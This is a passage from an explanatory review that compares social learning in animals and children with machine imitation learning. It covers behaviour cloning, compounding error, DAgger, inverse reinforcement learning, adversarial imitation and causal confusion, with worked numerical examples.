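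These results show that apes can copy some bodily actions, but not that they readily learn new ones. Subiaul found that even apes raised this way copied familiar actions well but, compared with children, copied new ones poorly. Tennie and colleagues describe a gorilla whose movements researchers had recorded almost completely before testing her. Every action she seemed to copy was one she already performed. Upbringing also complicates comparisons between species. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, argue that apes' performance on social tasks depends on how they grew up, and that researchers rely too much on Western children to represent humans.

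### The nearest machine methods

Machines can also use a demonstration in different ways. Behaviour cloning trains an agent to copy the demonstrator's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward the demonstrator was pursuing. Other methods reward an agent for reaching the states seen in a demonstration, or use the demonstration only to guide the agent's exploration.

Clones resemble animals and children only partly, even where their behaviour looks the same. A clone copies needless steps, such as tugging twice at a locked drawer, much as children copy an adult who puts a stick into a hole for no purpose. But the children may be following what they take to be a rule, while the clone only reproduces its data.

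| Kind of learning | What the observer learns | Nearest machine method | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local and stimulus enhancement | Which place or object to investigate | Guided exploration | An engineer decides how strongly the demonstration steers the agent, and may also give it the demonstrator's actions. |
| Observational conditioning | Whether something is good or bad | Learning the value of a situation from another agent's outcomes | The machine usually needs the outcome as a number, while a child reacts directly to a scream. |
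| Emulation | What happened to the object | Training towards observed states | An engineer chooses which features of the state count. Rewarding every intermediate state can also tie the agent to the demonstrator's route. |
| Goal emulation | What the demonstrator wanted | Inverse reinforcement learning | Standard methods assume that the demonstrator is fairly successful, while a child can infer a goal from a failed attempt. |
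| Imitation | The form of the action | Behaviour cloning | The recording already contains the right commands, while a child has to find the matching movements. |
| Learning what not to do | Which actions to avoid | Training on demonstrations labelled as failures | Somebody has to supply the labels, while a child may recognise a mistake from an "Oops". |

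## Can learning from others arise from reinforcement?

Engineers who use behaviour cloning or inverse reinforcement learning design the agent to learn from demonstrations. But an agent whose only reward comes from its own success might also start to watch others if doing so helps it succeed. Social learning would then be a product of reinforcement rather than a separate way to learn. Some psychologists have defended this view since the 1940s, and researchers can now test it by putting an expert next to an agent that learns from reward.

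### Rewarding children for matching

Miller and Dollard argued that children imitate because imitation is rewarded, a theory Bandura later attacked. *Vicarious Reinforcement is a Result of Earlier Learning* (Cigales, 1995) describes the two processes they proposed. In matched-dependent behaviour, the learner uses another person's action as a cue. Suppose two people are waiting for a bus and only one can see down the road. When she walks to the kerb, the other follows and gets on the bus, so he will follow more readily next time. In copying, the learner compares his performance with the model's and finds it rewarding when the two become more alike, as when a language student repeats a recorded phrase until it sounds right.

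Both processes depend on rewards for particular matches, but children also copy acts without being rewarded for it. In 1964 Donald Baer and James Sherman used a talking puppet to praise young children whenever they copied its nodding, mouthing or nonsense speech. Some of the children also began to copy the way the puppet pressed a bar, although it never praised them for that. Psychologists call this generalised imitation. Sherman, Clark and Kelly describe other studies from the 1960s in which trainers used rewards to teach imitation to children who did not imitate at first. Once the children could copy some acts, they copied new ones without any reward. Cigales reports a similar result with 10-month-old infants, whose mothers showed them 15 actions with toys and praised them for copying ten. The infants came to copy the other five more often too.

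Behaviourists have an answer to Bandura's question of how a child produces a new act the first time. The earliest imitations can happen by chance, or an adult can reward rough attempts and gradually require closer ones. After enough imitations have been rewarded, they form a response class, a group of behaviours that become more or less frequent together because they have had the same consequences. A new act that resembles the others can join the class without being rewarded itself, and an occasional reward for some members maintains them all.

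Reinforcement explains why a child tries to match an adult better than it explains how the child finds the matching movement. A child who sees an adult puff out her cheeks can't see his own face to compare, whereas a language student can hear his own voice alongside a recording. The child's new act counts as imitation only because it matches what the adult did, so he must already have some way to connect the adult's movement to his own.

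Cigales also tested whether seeing another person rewarded acts as reinforcement. In one experiment, 32 preschool children tended to make the choices they had seen a model rewarded for. In a second experiment, 48 children did not imitate the rewarded choices when what they saw conflicted with the consequences they had experienced themselves. Cigales concluded that another person's reward is a cue whose meaning a child has learned. The result shows that experience can change how children respond to the cue. It cannot show that they responded only because of earlier rewards, because preschool children already have too much other experience.

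### The same learning from different information

In *What's Social About Social Learning?* (2012), Heyes argues more broadly that animals and people learn from others with the same associative mechanisms they use to learn alone. These mechanisms form links between events, such as a tone and food, or a press and a door opening. They include Pavlovian conditioning as well as reinforcement, so Heyes does not claim that every observer needs a reward.

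Part of the evidence is that the ability to learn from others is correlated with the ability to learn alone. In a survey of 62 primate species, those that learned more from others also invented more. Among male zebra finches, which learn their songs from other males, birds with more complex songs needed fewer trials to learn to flip a lid off food. Animals that live alone can also learn socially, although they are unlikely to have evolved a special mechanism for it. Four red-footed tortoises that watched a trained tortoise walk round a fence to reach food made the detour themselves, while four that saw no demonstration all failed. If watching made no difference, the chance that all four successes would be among the watchers is 1 in 70. Heyes notes that it would help to know more about how much social experience such animals had.

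A more specific test looks for side effects of associative learning. Rats come to prefer a food after smelling it on another rat's breath. If they have already learned to like marjoram this way and then smell marjoram and cinnamon together, associative theories predict that they will learn less about cinnamon, because marjoram already predicts what follows. This effect is called blocking. A first study didn't find it, but a second did after giving the rats five early exposures to the first smell instead of one.

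Heyes locates the social part of social learning in what the learner perceives, attends to and wants. Pinyon jays, which live in large groups, were better at learning to uncover food when they could watch another bird, but the less social Clark's nutcrackers were not. This may simply be because the jays watch other birds more closely. Experience can also direct attention. Zenaida doves from a colony that fed together peacefully learned more readily from other doves, while those from a colony that fought over food learned more readily from grackles, another species they fed beside.

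In *Social Learning Strategies*, Kendal, Boogert and colleagues agree that social learning relies partly on associative mechanisms but argue that it also relies on others. They cite research in which children, chimpanzees and gorillas learned better from a living demonstrator than from an inanimate one. Attention did not fully explain the difference, since the learners also seemed to process and remember the living demonstrator's actions better. If this is right, demonstrators affect how an observer stores information as well as what it takes in.

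### How an older gull helps a younger one

Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2019), in *Social learning through associative processes*, turned the associative view into a computer model. A simulated animal learns how much reward to expect after each stimulus and how much to expect from each response to that stimulus. It corrects both estimates using prediction errors, much like a temporal-difference learner. When it meets several stimuli at once, it adds their values.

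Suppose a young gull sees an adult beside some unfamiliar food. Let v(adult) and v(food) be the values of approaching each, and u the reward for approaching. The value of approaching the food then changes by

Δv(food) = α[u − v(adult) − v(food)]

In the simulations, α is 0.1 and a reward can be worth 25. Suppose the young gull has ten possible behaviours and a built-in tendency to approach adults, with v(adult) = 5 and everything else at 0. Under the model's rule for choosing actions, it approaches the food 10% of the time when alone and 94% of the time when the adult is there. One rewarded approach beside the adult raises v(food) by 0.1 × (25 − 5) = 2, so the gull will then approach the food 45% of the time when alone. It has learned from its own reward, but the adult's presence made it much more likely to get that reward.

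The same equation shows how a learner can become dependent on its companion. If v(adult) were already 25, the prediction error would be 0 and the gull would learn nothing about the food. The gull also needs to meet the food alone, so that v(food) has to account for the whole reward. Lind and colleagues' simulated learner met the food alone 80% of the time and with an experienced animal 20% of the time, and it learned faster than one that was always alone.

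Others can also help a learner master a long sequence of steps by leaving a task half finished. Young black rats learn to strip pine cones by getting partly opened cones from their mothers, while rats that find only whole cones never learn. A rat with a nearly finished cone only has to discover the last step, and can then work backwards one step at a time. This shortens the search, just as rewarding each click of the four-step lock does.

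The learning rules worked only with predispositions that the researchers built into the simulated animals. The young gull had to be inclined to approach other gulls. In another simulation, an animal learned to escape from a predator after hearing warning calls, but only because it found the calls unpleasant from birth. Such predispositions are plausible, but they make up much of the social part of the model.

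Within these limits, the model can produce local enhancement, stimulus enhancement, observational conditioning and some kinds of emulation. It can also learn to match a familiar act, such as pecking when others peck, if matching brings food. Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016), in *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, reached a similar conclusion about how a new skill spreads among bumblebees. But the animal in Lind and colleagues' model learns the value of a response only by performing it and has no memory for a sequence of events, so it could not watch a film of several new acts and reproduce them later, as the children in Bandura's experiment did.

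### When does reward make an agent watch?

Reward can teach an agent to watch others only if their behaviour gives it information it doesn't already have. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a report from DeepMind, includes a short proof of this. The proof assumes that the agent sees everything that affects its reward, stores a separate value for every situation, and has a reward that doesn't depend on what an expert does. If the agent can see that the goal is on the left, for example, going left is worth the same whether the expert goes left or right. The expert's behaviour doesn't change the correct values, so reward can't teach the agent to use it.

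Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, had already found this pattern in an experiment. Their agent, the learner, moved through two rooms with a goal in one of eight corners. A second agent, the teacher, always knew where the goal was and went straight to it. The learner saw a map of the rooms with both agents on it, but was not told that the teacher was an agent. It was rewarded only for reaching the goal, not for following the teacher. The learner still found the goal faster with the teacher there than without when the map didn't show the goal. The teacher made no difference to how well the learner eventually did if the goal was on the map.

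The researchers then added rooms and let the learner see only its immediate surroundings, so it had to keep the teacher in view. It learned to approach the teacher and follow it to the goal, even in a building with nine rooms, without further training. But when the researchers removed the teacher, the learner went only to goals it could already see. Otherwise it waited in the first room for the teacher to appear. It had passed through these rooms many times without learning its way around, because it had never needed to. When the researchers hid the teacher more and more often during training, the learner eventually managed alone.

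These agents learned socially from reward alone, but the task made this easier. The learner could find the goal by wandering, so it received some rewards from which it could learn that the teacher was useful. It also needed to know only where the teacher was going, so what it learned was closer to local enhancement than to imitation.

### When guessing is expensive

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues made the task harder in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Three identical goal tiles lie on a grid, and the agent has to keep visiting them in an order it can't see. The first tile always earns +1. After that, a correct tile earns +1 and a wrong one −1.5. With two tiles to choose from, a random guess earns (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25 on average, so an agent that can't yet work out the order does best to stop after the first tile. All the agents that trained alone did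 this.

The learner shared the grid with other agents that could already do the task. These agents changed from red to blue as they collected rewards, so their success was visible. Every agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still stopped after one tile. The researchers explain why with a simpler example, in which an agent sees an expert use a key to open a door. If the agent itself earns no reward during that attempt, its policy-gradient update is zero and it learns nothing from what it saw. A temporal-difference learner has a similar problem, because when it expects no reward anywhere, it has no need to distinguish an open door from a closed one.

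Ndousse and colleagues added a second task, predicting the next image from the current one and the agent's own action. An agent that fails to predict the door opening now makes an error, and correcting that error changes the network even when there is no reward. Predicting the images well also requires predicting what the experts will do. With this addition, most of the learners scored higher than the experts. They waited while an expert found the order by trial and error and incurred the penalties, then followed the expert.

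The learners could also follow new experts through a maze they had never seen, where agents trained to copy recorded demonstrations did poorly. As in Borsa and colleagues' experiment, a learner that always trained with an expert came to depend on it. When the researchers switched one learner to training alone three-quarters of the time, it could both follow an expert and navigate alone, and it did better alone than agents that had never met an expert.

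Ordinary reinforcement learning failed without the prediction task, which is not a reward, so this experiment counts against the claim that reward alone is enough in practice. Reward still determined whether the agent followed anyone, and an agent that scored badly by following an expert could learn to stop.

### Following, then remembering

Borsa and colleagues' learner followed a teacher but remembered little of the route. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to remember a demonstration after the expert had left. In a simulated world with hills and obstacles, the agent must visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. With five spheres, a random order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. The agent senses its surroundings with a grid of 14 × 14 rays, each of which returns the type and distance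 of the object it hits. A programmed expert that knows the order comes and goes during training.

The researchers measured how much the agent gained from the expert by

CT = ½(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½(A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the expert's score, and the A's are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, for the first half only, or not at all. If the expert scores 20, an agent that can only follow scores 20, 10 and 0, which gives 0.75. An agent that follows and then remembers scores 20, 20 and 0, which gives 1. An agent that can do the task alone scores 20 in all three cases, which gives 0.

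In a simple world with four spheres, a single agent went through all these stages. It first learned to move about, then to follow the expert, and then to remember the order. Finally it learned to try out orders for itself, and it beat the expert by taking more efficient paths. Agents that never met an expert learned only to avoid the spheres. Following an expert therefore led the agent to learn on its own, which reward alone had not achieved.

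The researchers removed one ingredient at a time to see which ones mattered:

| What they removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The expert | The agent avoided the spheres and scored 0. |
| Memory | It couldn't connect what it saw with what it had seen before, and scored 0. |
| An added task of predicting where the expert is | It treated the expert as background noise and scored 0. |
| The expert's absences | It learned to follow but could not continue alone. |
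| Gradually harder worlds | It did much worse in complex worlds. |

Like the predispositions in Lind and colleagues' model and the biased attention in Heyes's theory, the prediction task makes the agent notice others before it has learned that they are useful. The researchers compare the task with the attention infants pay to moving living things, and suggest that it might be unnecessary in a simpler world or with a stronger learning method. Borsa and colleagues' agents did not need it, probably because they could find the reward on their own.

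Bhoopchand and colleagues used a two-action test to check that the information came from the expert. The agent could follow each order of spheres in either direction for the same reward. In 1,000 trials, every circuit it completed went in the direction the expert had shown. The agent could also learn from a recorded human player, though the researchers used only one person. They call this imitation, but it may not meet the stricter definition, which requires copying the form of an action. The agent might have remembered a path, a series of places or an order of colours instead.

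*The SocialAI school*, a set of environments based on developmental psychology, includes a task closer to learning how to use an unfamiliar tool. An agent watches a peer use a new object and has to use it the same way. Reinforcement learning agents did not learn to do this in general. They learned to use a peer's pointing in familiar situations but not in new ones. Reward can therefore produce useful social learning in machines, but in these experiments it did not produce children's broad ability to copy new acts.

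### Why copying everyone fails

Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent also copied an expert that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and kept using that order after the expert left. It had trained only with near-perfect experts, so its training gave it no reason to learn when not to copy. An animal or agent surrounded by others of mixed ability needs to be more careful about which ones it copies.

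The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that copying without such care may not benefit a population at all. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10. Some individuals work it out for themselves at a cost of 4, and so always earn 6. The others copy a random member of the previous generation for free. In each generation there is a 20% chance that the world changes and the old behaviour becomes useless. If nearly everyone else learns alone, a copier is right 80% of the time and earns 8 on average, so copying spreads. But copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be out of date. If a fraction p of the population copies, the probability q that a copier is right settles at

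q = 0.8(1 − p)/(1 − 0.8p)

At p = 0.625, q is 0.6 and copiers earn 6, the same as everybody else, so copying has no further advantage. The population is no better off than if nobody copied. This result is called Rogers's paradox. It is a paradox because learning from others seems to have done people a great deal of good. If everybody copied, nobody would notice when the world changed, and eventually no one would be right.

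The paradox disappears if individuals are selective. Suppose everyone copies first, can check without reducing their payoff whether the behaviour still works, and learns alone only if it doesn't. They earn 10 in the 80% of generations without a change and 6 in the rest, an average of 9.2. Real checks reduce the payoff, but they can reduce it a good deal before this strategy is worse than always learning alone.

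The social learning strategies tournament, whose results appeared in 2010, tested more elaborate rules. Entrants submitted 104 strategies for simulated agents that could choose among 100 behaviours with changing rewards. In each round, an agent could try a new behaviour, observe another agent's, or use one it already knew to collect a reward. The winning strategy learned almost entirely by observing, but it gave less weight to older information and limited the number of rounds it spent learning. Observing worked well partly because agents usually used the best behaviour they knew, so observers tended to see good ones. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues, 2026) points out that observers also received a rough measure of how much the behaviour earned. Copying in the tournament was therefore more selective than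 in Rogers's model.

Kendal and colleagues review evidence that people and other animals follow similar rules about when and whom to copy. They copy more when a task is hard, when they are uncertain, or when their present behaviour brings little reward, and they prefer to copy successful or high-ranking individuals. These rules can fail, for example when people ignore their own information to follow a crowd whose members are also following others. Lind and colleagues suggest that animals may learn some of these rules by reinforcement, since copying a good forager brings food more often than copying a poor one.

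An agent often can't see others' rewards. Mirzaei and colleagues designed a method for an agent that chooses repeatedly among several actions and sees only what others choose. The others may be experts, beginners, random, or pursuing a different goal. The agent estimates each one's policy, then considers how concentrated that policy is on particular actions and how far it departs from what the agent would choose from its own experience. In simulations, the agent picked out useful agents to learn from even among random and poor ones, and learned faster from others who were not yet experts. The researchers also proved that the agent eventually settles on the best action. This selectivity is built into the method, whereas Ndousse and colleagues' agents had to learn from reward when an expert was worth following.

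## How does a machine copy demonstrations, and when does copying fail?

Engineers who already have a good demonstrator don't need an agent that works out whom to follow. They can record the demonstrator and train the agent on the recording. The simplest way is behaviour cloning, which treats each recorded action as the right answer for its situation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the usual loss function, the number that training makes as small as possible. In simplified form it is

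L(θ) = −E[log π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability the clone gives to action a in situation s, and E is the average over all recorded pairs. The loss would be 0 if the clone gave every recorded action a probability of 1. In the locked-drawer example, the demonstrator tugs twice before pressing the catch, so a clone that presses with probability p has a loss of −(1/3) log p − (2/3) log(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 1/3, so the clone copies the useless tugs.

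For steering angles and other actions that can take any value, engineers often minimise the squared difference between the clone's action and the recorded one. This works badly when there are two good ways to do something. If half the drivers in the data pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the squared difference is smallest when the clone drives straight at the tree. Some newer methods avoid this by learning the alternatives separately instead of averaging them.

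A low loss shows only that the clone predicts well in situations the demonstrator reached. *Physical AI* points out that the clone may still fail when it acts for itself, because its actions can lead to situations the recordings don't cover.

### Why small errors grow

Suppose a clone drives a 100-step route and chooses the wrong action in 1% of the situations the demonstrator met. One wrong action takes it towards the edge of the road. The demonstrator never drove there, so the data contain no examples of how to get back, and the next action is more likely to be wrong too. Researchers call this compounding error.

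*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a clone with error rate ε on the demonstrator's situations makes at most T²ε extra mistakes in a task of T steps. For the driving clone, this bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, so it could go wrong at every step. That happens if the clone always errs on the first step, enters situations the demonstrator never met, and keeps making mistakes there. If it would have acted correctly in the demonstrator's other 99 steps, its error rate on the demonstrator's situations is still exactly 1 in 100.

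Suppose instead that the errors are spread evenly and the clone still can't recover from any of them. It then makes about 37 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 114 in 200, so doubling the task's length roughly triples the mistakes. At an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the length nearly quadruples them, from about 5 to 19, as the T² in the bound suggests.

The bound is much lower if mistakes are easy to correct. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy that errs on a share ε of the steps in its own attempts has an extra cost of at most uTε. With u = 1, T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1. However, ε is now the error rate in situations the learner reaches, including the edge of the road, and ordinary behaviour cloning does nothing to keep that rate low.

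### Asking the expert

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to train the learner on the situations it reaches itself:

1. Record the expert and train a first clone.
2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new clone, and repeat from step 2.

The expert doesn't have to drive to the edge of the road to show how to recover, because the clone gets there by itself and the expert can then supply the right action. Ross and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining the clone on all the situations collected this way produces a policy with a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself. The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to the length of the task. The proof assumes that some available policy can predict the expert's answers well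 across all the situations collected.

In one test, a person demonstrated how to steer a go-kart round a floating track in a video game. With ordinary cloning, the kart kept falling off, and more demonstrations didn't help because the laps were similar and contained few mistakes to recover from. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of data per round, the kart never fell off. In a second test, a planning program demonstrated how to play Super Mario Bros. The program always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its clone often got stuck right beside one. DAgger's clones also got stuck at first, but then learned from the program's answers how to get free.

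The drawback is that an expert has to be available throughout training. Some robotics researchers reduce the expert's work with HG-DAgger, a variant in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses this method.

### How much can an expert save the learner?

An expert may also be able to estimate the total penalty that each possible action will eventually lead to. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) compared learning from such an expert with learning from reward alone.

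In their clearest example, a path forks nine times in a row, which gives it 512 possible ends. Each end has a cost that varies randomly around its own average, and the agent wants the end with the lowest average. Without an expert, the agent has to try the ends, because it can't use the cost at one to predict the cost at another. If an expert can tell the agent which way is better at each fork, the first answer rules out 256 ends, and nine answers are enough to find the best.

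Sun and colleagues measured regret, which is how much worse the agent did in total over N attempts than if it had always acted optimally. In a forking path with S situations, the regret of any reinforcement learning method grows at least in proportion to √(SN). An agent with the expert's estimates can keep its regret within a fixed multiple of ln S, however many attempts it makes. For nine forks, S is 1,023, so after 1,000 attempts √(SN) is about 1,011, while ln S is about 7. These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how fast regret grows rather than its actual size.

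The advantage is usually smaller in other tasks. If the expert's estimates are noisy, the guarantee for learning from the expert is still better than those for standard reinforcement learning methods by a factor of about √(HAS), where H is the number of steps, A the number of actions and S the number of situations. With 100 steps, 4 actions and 1,000 situations, the factor is about 630.

This theory doesn't apply to ordinary demonstrations, because a recording contains neither the expert's estimates nor answers about new situations. Sun and colleagues used trained networks as experts. One task was to swing up a simulated two-link pendulum within 200 steps. Ordinary policy-gradient methods rarely found any reward, and failed to improve in six of ten trials. Their method, which learned from an expert, scored 5.8% higher than the expert on this task and 25% higher when balancing a pole on a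 cart. It could outperform the expert because the action with the best estimated result isn't always the one the expert takes.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the T² bound, for years a standard argument for methods such as DAgger, is often too pessimistic.

A clone that gets an average of one step in 100 wrong could be making one mistake in every 100-step attempt, or getting one attempt in 100 wrong from beginning to end. If a single mistake ruins an attempt, the clone fails every time in the first case but only once in 100 attempts in the second. The older analysis counts wrong steps, so it has to allow for the first case. Foster and colleagues instead count attempts that contain any departure from the expert. The clone and a predictable expert act identically until the first departure, so the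 chance of a departure is the same whichever of them is choosing the actions, and it can be estimated from the demonstrations.

The logarithmic loss suits this analysis because adding it up over an attempt gives the (negative) logarithm of the probability that the clone would choose the whole sequence of actions. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − δ, the clone's average total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

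8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

Here R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| the number of candidate policies and n the number of demonstrations. With R = 1, 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.085, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

Three conditions must hold for the bound not to depend on the length of the task. One of the candidate policies must match the expert exactly, the policy must use the same adjustable numbers at every step, and the total reward must not grow with the task's length. If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, the bound grows in proportion to the length, but not to its square. Under these conditions, no method that questions the expert can do better in general. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task.

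Asking the expert can still help when the conditions don't hold. The go-kart's controller was a simple linear formula applied to a small image, so it probably couldn't reproduce a person's steering exactly. Experts that act partly at random are harder to copy, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length of the task.

### Steering is harder to copy than words

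The guarantee requires the clone to have a good chance of choosing exactly the expert's action. This is realistic for a chess move or the next word of a text, but a clone almost never reproduces a steering angle to the last decimal place. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a clone's errors in tasks with continuous actions can grow exponentially with the task's length, even in a stable system, where small disturbances die away.

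Suppose a vehicle is a distance x from its path, and without steering this distance shrinks to 0.9x at each step. The demonstrator stays exactly on the path, so every recording shows x = 0 and no steering. A clone that steers away from the path by 0.2x fits these recordings perfectly, since 0.2 × 0 = 0. But with this clone steering, x grows to 1.1x at each step, so a deviation of one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

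In this simple case, a clone that never steers would also fit the recordings, and it would be safe. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks where the learner could be in either of two worlds, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which. In each world the expert's corrections keep the system stable, but the same corrections would make the other world unstable. Doing nothing would still be safe in both worlds, but it would imitate the expert poorly. Any smooth, predictable policy that imitates the expert well will therefore make one of the worlds unstable. This holds for every method that learns only from demonstrations.

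Policies that aren't smooth and predictable in this sense can do better. In a simulation of such a task, an ordinary clone drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which starts with random numbers and gradually refines them into an action, drifted less. Action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without new observations, improved the result further. The stable system can then correct a small deviation without the policy reacting wrongly to it. But all the learned policies eventually did worse than sending no commands or random ones. Those two baselines had larger errors at first, but their errors didn't accumulate.

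Better data can also solve the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a practical way to do this by disturbing the expert during some demonstrations, so that the recordings include corrections. The paper's guarantee for action chunking applies only if the system is stable without control. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses another influence on how errors grow, which is how strongly the robot's motor controller corrects its position.

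### Working out what the demonstrator wanted

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour the best choice. The agent can then use reinforcement learning to maximise this reward, including in situations the demonstrator never met. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng suggested this for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how much each consideration should count. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which might include speed and distance from other cars, and used demonstrations to learn a policy that scores well on that reward.

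Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A reward that is the same for everything makes every behaviour equally good, including the one observed. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which behaviour is best. And the demonstrator may never have faced a choice that would distinguish between two goals.

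Economists who infer people's preferences from their choices have the same difficulty. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that a standard model in economics is equivalent to one in inverse reinforcement learning. Both assume that people usually choose the better action but sometimes don't:

P(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

Here Q is the value of taking an action in a situation, and the sum runs over all available actions. With two options, this is the same curve that reward models use, and it has the same limitation. We can infer only differences in value from choices, which leaves one number undetermined in each situation. Potential-based shaping relies on this same freedom. One solution in economics is to assume that the reward for one action in each situation is already known.

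The ambiguity often does no harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an agent needs only a reward that leads to the same best policies as the true one. Problems arise when circumstances change. Suppose a driver always takes the coast road, which is both the shortest route and the prettiest. A reward for short trips and a reward for sea views explain this choice equally well, but they lead to different routes once a shorter inland road opens.

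### Matching where the expert goes

An agent that only needs to behave like the expert may not need to recover the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that finding a reward with no restrictions on its form, and then maximising it, amounts to choosing a policy that visits the same situations and takes the same actions there as often as the expert does. Their method aims for this match directly.

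The method trains two networks together. One is the agent's policy. The other, the discriminator, receives a situation and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the agent rather than the expert. The policy π makes the following expression as small as possible, while the discriminator makes it as large as possible:

E_agent[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

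The last term encourages the policy to keep some randomness. The agent learns to minimise log D. If the discriminator assigns a 90% probability to an action being the agent's, log D is −0.11. If it assigns only 10%, log D is −2.30, which is lower and so better. If the agent drifts to the edge of the road, log D is high because the expert never went there, and the agent learns to avoid the steps that led to it. Once the discriminator can do no better than chance at telling the two apart, the agent's behaviour matches the expert's.

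Ho and Ermon compared adversarial imitation with behaviour cloning on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. It matched the expert at making a humanoid figure walk, where cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations in a simple reaching task. Adversarial imitation removes the need to write a reward, but the agent still has to learn by trial and error, and it needed about as much practice in the simulator as training the experts by reward had taken.

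### Copying a symptom instead of a cause

A recording shows what happened alongside an action but not what caused it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on almost exactly when the driver is braking, so a clone that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone doesn't stop for a pedestrian. If the engineers cover the dashboard, a clone has to learn from the view through the windscreen, and it drives well.

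More information can therefore make a clone worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V in which one clone was given its car's recent path and another wasn't. The first predicted recorded driving better, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the second. Testing on more recordings wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the misleading clue predicts the driving in those too.

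To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs. With 10 inputs, there are 1,024 subsets. They then tested which subset worked, either by asking the expert about situations where versions of the network using different subsets disagreed, or by letting those versions act and comparing their rewards. Asking the expert would quickly rule out the brake light as a cause, since an expert brakes for a pedestrian whether or not the light is on. This took far fewer questions than DAgger.

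The same problem takes other forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with clones that learn to repeat their previous action, because an expert's actions usually change little from one moment to the next. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee with a cup that always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and fail when somebody moves the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) directs the clone to the relevant parts of the image by using records of where the demonstrator looked.

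*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each known form of the problem has needed its own fix or the laborious general remedy of questioning the expert, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another. More data may not help, because if one input always equals the expert's action, a model can solve the prediction problem exactly by copying that input.

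### When the expert knows more than the learner

Sometimes the recording doesn't include the cause of the expert's action. Suppose an expert knows which of two doors hides a prize and always goes straight to it. A clone without this knowledge sees the expert choose each door half the time, so it chooses at random. Looking through a window would reveal the prize, but the expert never needed to look, so the clone doesn't learn to. With DAgger, the clone could at least learn to try the other door after opening the wrong one, because the expert would have told it what to do in that situation.

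*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a common version of this problem, in which the learner gets the relevant information late or with noise. For example, a laboratory result may arrive only after the learner has to act. An extra measurement can improve the clone's predictions on the recordings, but the clone may still be unreliable when conditions change.

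### Learning how to experiment by watching

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a passive learner can learn about causes, although these examples seem to suggest that it can pick up only correlations. A recording of someone entering a lock's combination teaches only that combination, but a learner can pick up a method by watching someone find out how a lock works.

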